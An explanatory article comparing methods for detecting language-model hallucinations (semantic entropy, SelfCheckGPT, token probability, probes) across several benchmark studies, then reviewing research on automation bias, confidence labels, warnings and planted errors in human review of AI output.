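Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 article in *Nature* by Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal made it widely known.

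The software again starts with several answers to one question. It then puts two answers in the same group only if an NLI model judges that each follows from the other. "It opened in 1912" and "The opening was in 1912" belong together. "It opened in April 1912" belongs in a separate group, because the month doesn't follow from the year alone. The last step is to calculate the entropy over the groups, where p is the share of the answers in a group:

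semantic entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

In the bridge example, three of the five answers say 1912, one says 1913 and one says 1921:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.95

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Five answers can give only seven different scores, including these:

| How five answers divide into groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
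| All five agree | 0 |
| Four and one | 0.50 |
| Three and two | 0.67 |
| Three, one and one | 0.95 |
| All five differ | 1.61 |

Five identical answers score 0 even if all five are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and not errors a model has learned.

In the *Nature* article, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning.

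### How the cheap signals compare on small models

Studies of such methods often use different models, questions and grading, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenHalDet avoids this problem because Li and colleagues ran all 16 detectors on the same answers. Its 17 datasets include trivia, reading comprehension, math, summaries, programming and the use of software tools. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered all the questions. For the methods that compare repeated answers, the models generated five extra answers to each question at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against reference solutions, and the researchers left out cases where a model declined to answer.

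The table gives the average AUROC over all datasets for eight of the methods. "Similarity" and "contradiction" are two versions of SelfCheckGPT.

| Method | Extra answers | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 short | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Word overlap between samples | 5 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity | 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
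| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction | 5 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIND, a probe | 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Word overlap and SelfCheckGPT were clearly better than asking the model for a percentage on Llama-3.2-3B, but the difference nearly disappeared on the two Qwen models. Token probability outperformed all the repeated-answer methods on three of the four models, although it needs only the original answer.

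The probe did best overall, but it had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained it on graded answers from the same dataset they tested it on. Probes often do worse on unfamiliar questions. Datta and colleagues also found that detectors based on internal signals beat SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But their detectors worked poorly in a new language when trained only on English data.

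The weaker methods also look somewhat better in the table than they are. For each detector and dataset, Li and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a high score should count as a sign of error or of correctness, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.45 would appear as 0.55. Users without graded answers can't make that correction, and they may need it. Semantic entropy was one of the three methods that scored below 0.5 in Cherif's tests on small models, where a simpler comparison of the claims in five answers had an AUROC of 0.64.

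### Word overlap with the right text

Word overlap did surprisingly well for a method that ignores meaning. On Llama-3.2-3B, it matched both versions of SelfCheckGPT, which use additional language models to compare the answers. It did worse than them on Llama-3.1-8B and as well or slightly better on the Qwen models. Averaged over all four models, the three methods were within about one percentage point of each other.

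A plagiarism checker also looks for shared wording, but a match with published text doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. A match with the model's own samples is informative because the samples vary more when the model is uncertain. If one answer gives 1912 and another gives 1921, they differ in fact as well as wording. The choice of comparison text therefore matters more than how literal the comparison is.

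Word overlap can still mislead when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For example, two correct summaries of an article may share few phrases. On summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, word overlap had an AUROC of 0.61, while the version of SelfCheckGPT that checks for contradictions reached 0.70.

Replacing an NLI model with word overlap saves little time, because most of the time goes to generating the extra answers. Li and colleagues timed the methods on 100 questions to Llama-3.2-3B. Token probability took 4.5 seconds, stated confidence took 11, word overlap took 435, and the two versions of SelfCheckGPT took 441 and 444. The exact times depend on the hardware and on how the software batches the work, but any method that needs five extra answers makes the model write about six times as much text.

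### Why results for semantic entropy differ

Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet than in the *Nature* article, and on three of the four models it ranked below stated confidence. It appears to do better in another comparison, in which Villani and colleagues at JPMorganChase tested 17 methods on ten models and eight sets of questions. By average rank, their own method, the Calibrated Entropy Score, was in the top group, and semantic entropy did not differ significantly from it.

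That result is weak evidence for semantic entropy. The Calibrated Entropy Score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of direct comparisons. Semantic entropy averaged 0.64 over the eight question sets on Llama-3-8B, about the same as in OpenHalDet, and 0.58 on GPT-4o-mini. Villani and colleagues also tested two Llama 2 models on the five question sets used in the *Nature* article, and semantic entropy averaged only 0.63 on each model. Differences in prompts and grading may explain part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.79.

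The two 2026 comparisons still differ in some places, and their setups suggest three possible reasons. Li and colleagues used five answers per question and the NLI model RoBERTa, while Villani and colleagues used ten answers and the larger DeBERTa. Their tasks also differed, since only OpenHalDet includes summaries, programs and tool use. The next table keeps the tasks roughly constant by comparing the AUROC of semantic entropy on five datasets that both groups used, for two similar Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

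| Dataset | Five answers, RoBERTa | Ten answers, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SVAMP (simpler math problems) | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The results for trivia are almost identical, so doubling the number of answers and using a larger NLI model don't always help. The largest gap is on the math problems in SVAMP. Li and colleagues told the models to solve them step by step, which produces long answers. Villani and colleagues showed the models five solved examples first, and their models may have answered more briefly.

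Long answers cause two problems for semantic entropy. First, two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, and an NLI model may then classify neither as following from the other. Second, both groups used a variant of the formula that gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, and Li and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer without correcting for length. If two answers are each 100 pieces long, with typical probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 per piece, the first gets about 600 times as much weight as the second. The entropy is then close to 0 even if the answers disagree.

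This would explain why the version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions did so much better on the same math problems, reaching 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.79 on SVAMP. It used the same five answers and the same kind of NLI model, so neither can explain semantic entropy's lower scores. Results from Villani and colleagues also suggest that the weighting is the problem. When they ignored the probabilities and just counted the answers in each group, as in the 1912 example, the average AUROC on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.58 to 0.62, with an improvement on all eight question sets.

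The best methods in that study had similar scores. The Calibrated Entropy Score measures the model's uncertainty at each token (word piece) of a single answer, and combines the average with the highest value. Its median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for ordinary token probability. Kernel language entropy needs ten answers and replaces the fixed groups of semantic entropy with degrees of similarity. Its different versions had medians of 0.647 to 0.651.

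### Errors that a model repeats

The dataset TruthfulQA shows how much repeated mistakes weaken these checks, because its authors wrote the questions to elicit common misconceptions. The table compares it with ordinary trivia for Llama-3.2-3B in OpenHalDet:

| Method | Trivia | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.83 | 0.62 |
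| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MIND, a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The test had only 154 questions about misconceptions, so each figure in the last column could be off by eight or nine points. But every method did worse on these questions, and the probe's score dropped the least. The probe's training data included graded answers to other questions about misconceptions.

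Asking more times doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a quarter of a model's wrong answers are misconceptions, which it repeats as reliably as its right answers, and the rest are guesses like those in the earlier example. All five answers then agree in 25% of the cases where the model is wrong, instead of 8%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 3. More repeats can't raise it above 4, because a quarter of the wrong answers pass the check as often as the right ones do.

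The share of such errors was much higher in tests by Pawar and colleagues. All the answers to a question, usually ten, fell into one group for 39% of the hallucinations in one question set and 99% in another. Even if the same had been true for every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of full agreement would have been only about 2.6 in the first set and about 1 in the second.

Not all of these errors were true repeats. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by how similar their embeddings were, rather than with an NLI model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning, and two amounts that differ in one digit can have almost the same embedding. Using the degree of similarity directly, without forming groups, raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten checks, so the answers had differed in ways that the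 grouping hid. But on finance and law questions, the same change only raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.54.

Disagreement can also be a false alarm. One of their questions was how many jurors there are in a criminal trial. The number depends on the jurisdiction, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, so a model may give a different correct answer each time it is asked.

### Larger and newer models

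OpenHalDet provides little evidence about the leading chatbots. Li and colleagues point out that closed models may behave differently, and their own results change with model size. They also ran seven of the datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. On those seven, the average AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 with Llama-3.2-3B to 0.71 with the larger model, while that of word overlap fell from 0.72 to 0.64. With the larger model, stated confidence beat every method that compares repeated answers on five of the seven. The advantage of asking again over asking for a percentage may therefore be specific to small models, which seem poor at stating their confidence.

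The tests on GPT-5.4 support this doubt. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven question sets that Pawar and colleagues used, and on four of them it was within 0.02 of chance. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may make fewer arbitrary guesses. If so, a larger share of their remaining errors could be stable ones that asking the question again doesn't reveal, but none of these comparisons tested that.

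The best settings vary too. In the experiments by Pawar and colleagues, ten answers worked best on average, but not on every set of questions. For a detector that combines token probabilities with semantic measures, the best temperature was 0.5 on ambiguous questions and 1.2 on questions that require several facts. Anyone using sample agreement on a new model or task should therefore first grade some answers and test whether agreement predicts which ones are right.

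### Asking a different model

Asking a second model can help because it might not share the first one's misconceptions. But the more often the two make the same mistake, the less their agreement tells a reader. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. If their wrong answers differ, a reader who compares them still gets a warning.

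Several studies have found that models often pick the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right. If 15 models each had an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user who doesn't know the law can't tell which one. The vote included weaker models, and a vote among only the best might have done better.

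*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of tests. In one, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. They agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to share more errors, so a model from another developer is usually a better second opinion. But more accurate models, which users would normally prefer for a second opinion, also shared more of their errors.

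*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong. The human figures also come from a different study.

The overlap is smaller in some tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and found only moderate correlations between their results. The highest was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others. An arithmetic slip may depend more on the individual model than a legal misconception does.

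A second model's agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when the two models share errors. Suppose two models each get 90% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, the second model agrees with 90% of the first model's right answers and about 3% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 27. If instead half of each model's errors are on the same questions, and the models pick the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, as in the Colombian test, the second model agrees with 94% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones, and the ratio falls to 2.2.

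## What people do with the result of a check

After a check, someone still has to decide whether to use the answer. In experiments, people with a computer aid often followed its wrong advice and overlooked problems it hadn't flagged, although the rates vary widely. General warnings make people trust AI less without showing them which answers are wrong. Having people judge for themselves first, or making answers quicker to verify, seems to work better, but both have drawbacks.

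### Following the aid and relying on its silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a tool's wrong advice, as when an editor deletes a real reference because the tool flagged it as fake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, as when the editor overlooks a fake reference.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid on a simulated flight. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be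 wrong, but that the map and gauges never were. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six.

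The aid still raised the total score, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. On the 88 events where it worked, students with the aid got 83.0 right and those without it got 71.9. On the 12 where it failed, students with the aid got 5.6 right and those without it got 11.8. The abstract of the 1999 article says that students without an aid did better, which is true only for the events where the aid failed. At these rates, the aid would have lowered the total score if it had failed on more than about 20% of events.

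In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors mainly to attention. Someone with several tasks looks less at whatever the aid is supposed to handle, and so misses the problems it fails to catch. People can also look at the correct reading without taking it in, and then follow the aid's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions don't prevent them.

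Skitka's results fit this account. The students thought the aid missed more events than it did, estimating that it announced 81% of them when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

### When a passed check becomes the aid

A check on AI output is itself an automated aid, and a pass means that it raised no alarm. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels that show how confident a model is. One user took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which certification raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it and made them less vigilant.

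How much harm this does depends on the check. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Suppose that an editor who reads all 1,000 without a check notices half of the errors. With a check, the editor verifies every answer that fails and finds all the errors among them, but may or may not still read the answers that pass.

| Check | Errors found if the editor still reads the passes | Errors found if the editor stops reading them |
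|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Passes 90% of correct and 40% of wrong answers | 160 | 120 |
| Passes 95% of both | 105 | 10 |

The informative check helps even an editor who relies on it completely. The uninformative check does no harm if the editor ignores it, but an editor who trusts it finds a tenth as many errors as one with no check. A plagiarism score or a working link is close to the uninformative check if someone treats it as evidence of accuracy.

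Better checks may also make people less alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Rare targets can have this effect even without an aid. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images that resembled X-rays of luggage and missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A good check makes errors rarer among the answers that pass, so a reader may overlook a larger share of those that remain.

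### How often people follow wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of trials and the comparison group in 18.2%, after adjustment for sex, age, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The raw rates in the paper, 3.9% and 9.0%, are about half as high, apparently because they also count trials in which the AI was right.

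Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference, but say they can't prove it. Skill may also matter. In practice trials with two possible answers, cadets were right 77% of the time and the comparison group 52%, which is close to guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by following advice. The groups still responded differently to advice after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice trials measure skill only roughly. The comparison data also came from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, when people had more experience of AI.

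In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI support (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI moved with it to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert moved with the AI from the wrong side to the right one.

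By this measure, the AI reversed more correct judgements than wrong ones. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12, because the AI improved many estimates that didn't cross the threshold. Some of the 38 cases may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People seldom give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without AI.

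Radiologists seem to have done far worse in a study by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

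These studies are hard to compare because some report errors as a share of the cases with wrong advice and others as a share of all cases. The table gives both where possible. For the radiologists, it shows the drop in correct ratings when the advice was wrong.

| People and task | Misled, of cases with wrong advice | Misled, of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Students, simulated flight | 65% | 4% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 60% | 14% |
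| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 37% | 9% |
| Young adults, aircraft | 18% | 9% |
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 8% | 4% |
| Pathology experts, tumor cells | not reported | 7% |

The pathologists' 7% is far below the radiologists' 37% but close to the 9% that the same radiologists lost over all 50 mammograms. The figures in the second column depend heavily on how often the researchers made the aid fail, so the first column better shows what happens when someone gets a wrong answer.

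Errors in a language model's advice also affected doctors' diagnoses in a 2025 trial. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. Part of the gap may reflect the good advice that the first group didn't get in those three cases, rather than harm from the errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, 223 health professionals did worse with incorrect AI advice than with no advice.

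### Whether experts resist the bias

Some evidence suggests that experts follow AI too little rather than too much. Rosbach and colleagues' participants crossed the threshold with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, and seemed reluctant to accept contrary suggestions, whether right or wrong. On average, they gave slightly more weight to their own first estimate than to the AI's. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The model did well alone, so the physicians apparently made little use of its good advice.

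*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that some earlier studies report automation bias among experts, while others report little or none. Experience reduced reliance on the AI among pathologists and radiologists, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were still wrong too.

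Working conditions may explain part of the disagreement. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts only ten seconds per image in half of the trials. The AI's advice led experts to reverse correct judgements equally often with and without the limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (off by 28 points, against 19 without the limit). The experts also relied more on the AI overall when time was short. An expert who resists bad advice in a calm experiment may be less able to at the end of a long shift. But people could also be more careful when a patient depends on the answer than they are in an experiment.

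### The effort of objecting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how having to correct an error affects whether people report it. They showed 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI" that the researchers had in fact chosen, and asked whether the figure was correct. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they called a figure wrong, while the others only had to say it was wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

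People who had to enter a value objected less often, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues present the missed errors as a cognitive shortcut. However, this group was right slightly more often overall (68%, against 66%), although the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. The extra work made people more reluctant to object, but not clearly worse at telling correct figures from errors. A publisher who wants reviewers to catch as many errors as possible should still make objecting easy.

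The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. Participants had to know such a rule to see why one figure was correct, and only 21% accepted that figure. No group did the task without AI suggestions, so these rates show how hard the errors were to spot but not how much the suggestions contributed. They suggest that having a person approve an AI's work provides little protection against errors that person doesn't understand.

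Participants did equally well whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Offering the most accurate tenth a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 in basic pay, made no difference either. Perhaps participants were already trying hard, or the bonus was too small and too unlikely to motivate them.

People with a less favorable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct figures. That result may depend on the test, in which four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would score 57% and accepting everything 43%. When most of a model's output is correct, the same suspicion could lower accuracy.

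### Confidence labels and warnings

Warren and colleagues studied how people respond when an interface shows how reliable an answer is. They showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended starting a blood pressure drug at 500 milligrams twice a day, five times the correct dose. Most participants also saw an indicator of reliability, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or source icons.

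Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Their ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label therefore changed the ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

The researchers had put high and low labels on right and wrong answers alike, so the labels didn't indicate which answers were right. The experiment shows that people respond to such labels, but not whether accurate labels would improve their judgement. Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis is more encouraging, because readers ranked answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence.

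When participants then learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between the types of indicator disappeared. This is weak evidence about how useful the labels are in practice, because anyone who knows the truth no longer needs a label, and chatbot users usually don't find out. However, a misleading label can damage trust, which fell further after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones.

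Kahn and colleagues' cadets also responded to a claim about reliability. They changed their answer after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser with "extensive testing and training", and after 4.6% from one still in testing. The comparison group changed its answers at nearly the same rate for both advisers (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Favoring the tested adviser would be sensible if testing predicted accuracy, but in the experiment it didn't, because the researchers varied the adviser's description and the correctness of the advice separately.

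A general warning gives readers less information than a label because it is the same for every answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 500 Americans five conversations in which ChatGPT answered health questions. One group saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards about specific risks, with examples. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the first group and 2.73 in the others, a moderate effect (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones.

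The cards didn't make participants more confident about when to rely on AI. Participants who saw the cards rated that confidence at 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the group without cards, a difference that could be chance. The cards' effect on people's preference for AI over a search engine varied by task. They reduced it for medical questions and for help with a disability or illness, but not reliably for companionship, therapy or advice on a healthy lifestyle. The study didn't test whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones.

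A warning that lowers trust in all answers can lead readers to reject many right ones. Suppose readers accept 90% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers these shares to 75% and 50%. Readers are still 1.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. With 800 right and 200 wrong answers, the warning prevents 20 errors but leads readers to reject another 120 right answers. That may be a good trade for drug doses, but not for cooking tips. Li and Aral's colored highlighting also lowered trust on average, so it may involve the same trade-off.

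### Training and deciding first

Skitka tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The aid again gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed 3.84 of them on average, while those who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect on its own, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each instruction. Working in pairs didn't help either, perhaps because each student relied on the other. None of the measures reduced omission errors, in which students failed to notice something the aid had missed.

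Another approach is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways of making them think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

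Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, and people may then defend their own wrong answer. In a study where participants always decided first, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the comparison group in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem because they seem to include people who had already given the answer that the AI then recommended. Participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer.

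The order may matter less for doctors. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which doctors saw an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources.

### Making verification cheaper

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes earlier research as showing that people rely more on an aid when its answer is harder to verify. In five experiments with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had an AI help with mazes. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers on hard mazes if they made the answer much quicker to check, but made little difference on easy mazes, where checking was already quick. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced reliance on the AI's wrong ones, unlike the bonus Beck and colleagues offered.

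This helps explain why explanations so often fail. A fluent argument for an answer may take as long to verify as the answer itself, while a reader can check a claim against a source quotation beside it in seconds. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred such excerpts to links, partly because excerpts would save them work, and one admitted to skipping sources when in a hurry. Showing evidence can help even experts, as it did in the DeepFact study.

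Highlighting doubtful passages also saves effort by showing readers where to look first. However, Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of a model's answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject correct ones more often.

### Planting known errors

An organization can measure how alert its reviewers are by hiding known errors in the material they review, as researchers already do. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), for instance, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed.

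The reviewers' success with planted errors also gives an estimate of how many real errors the material contains:

estimated real errors = real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a batch of answers that passed a check. A reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 30 real errors. The estimated total number of real errors is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50, so the reviewer missed about 20.

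The formula works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, a reviewer would catch 82% of planted digit errors but only 31% of real errors that break a rule. If the batch contained 100 such real errors, the reviewer would find 31 and the formula would give a total of 38. The editor would then expect 7 more errors when 69 remained.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The best evidence for this comes from research on visual search, not on the review of AI text. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses in later periods when targets were rare. The practice made people more willing to report a target, not better at recognizing one, so it would also produce more false alarms. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time,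 and someone has to remove every one before publication.
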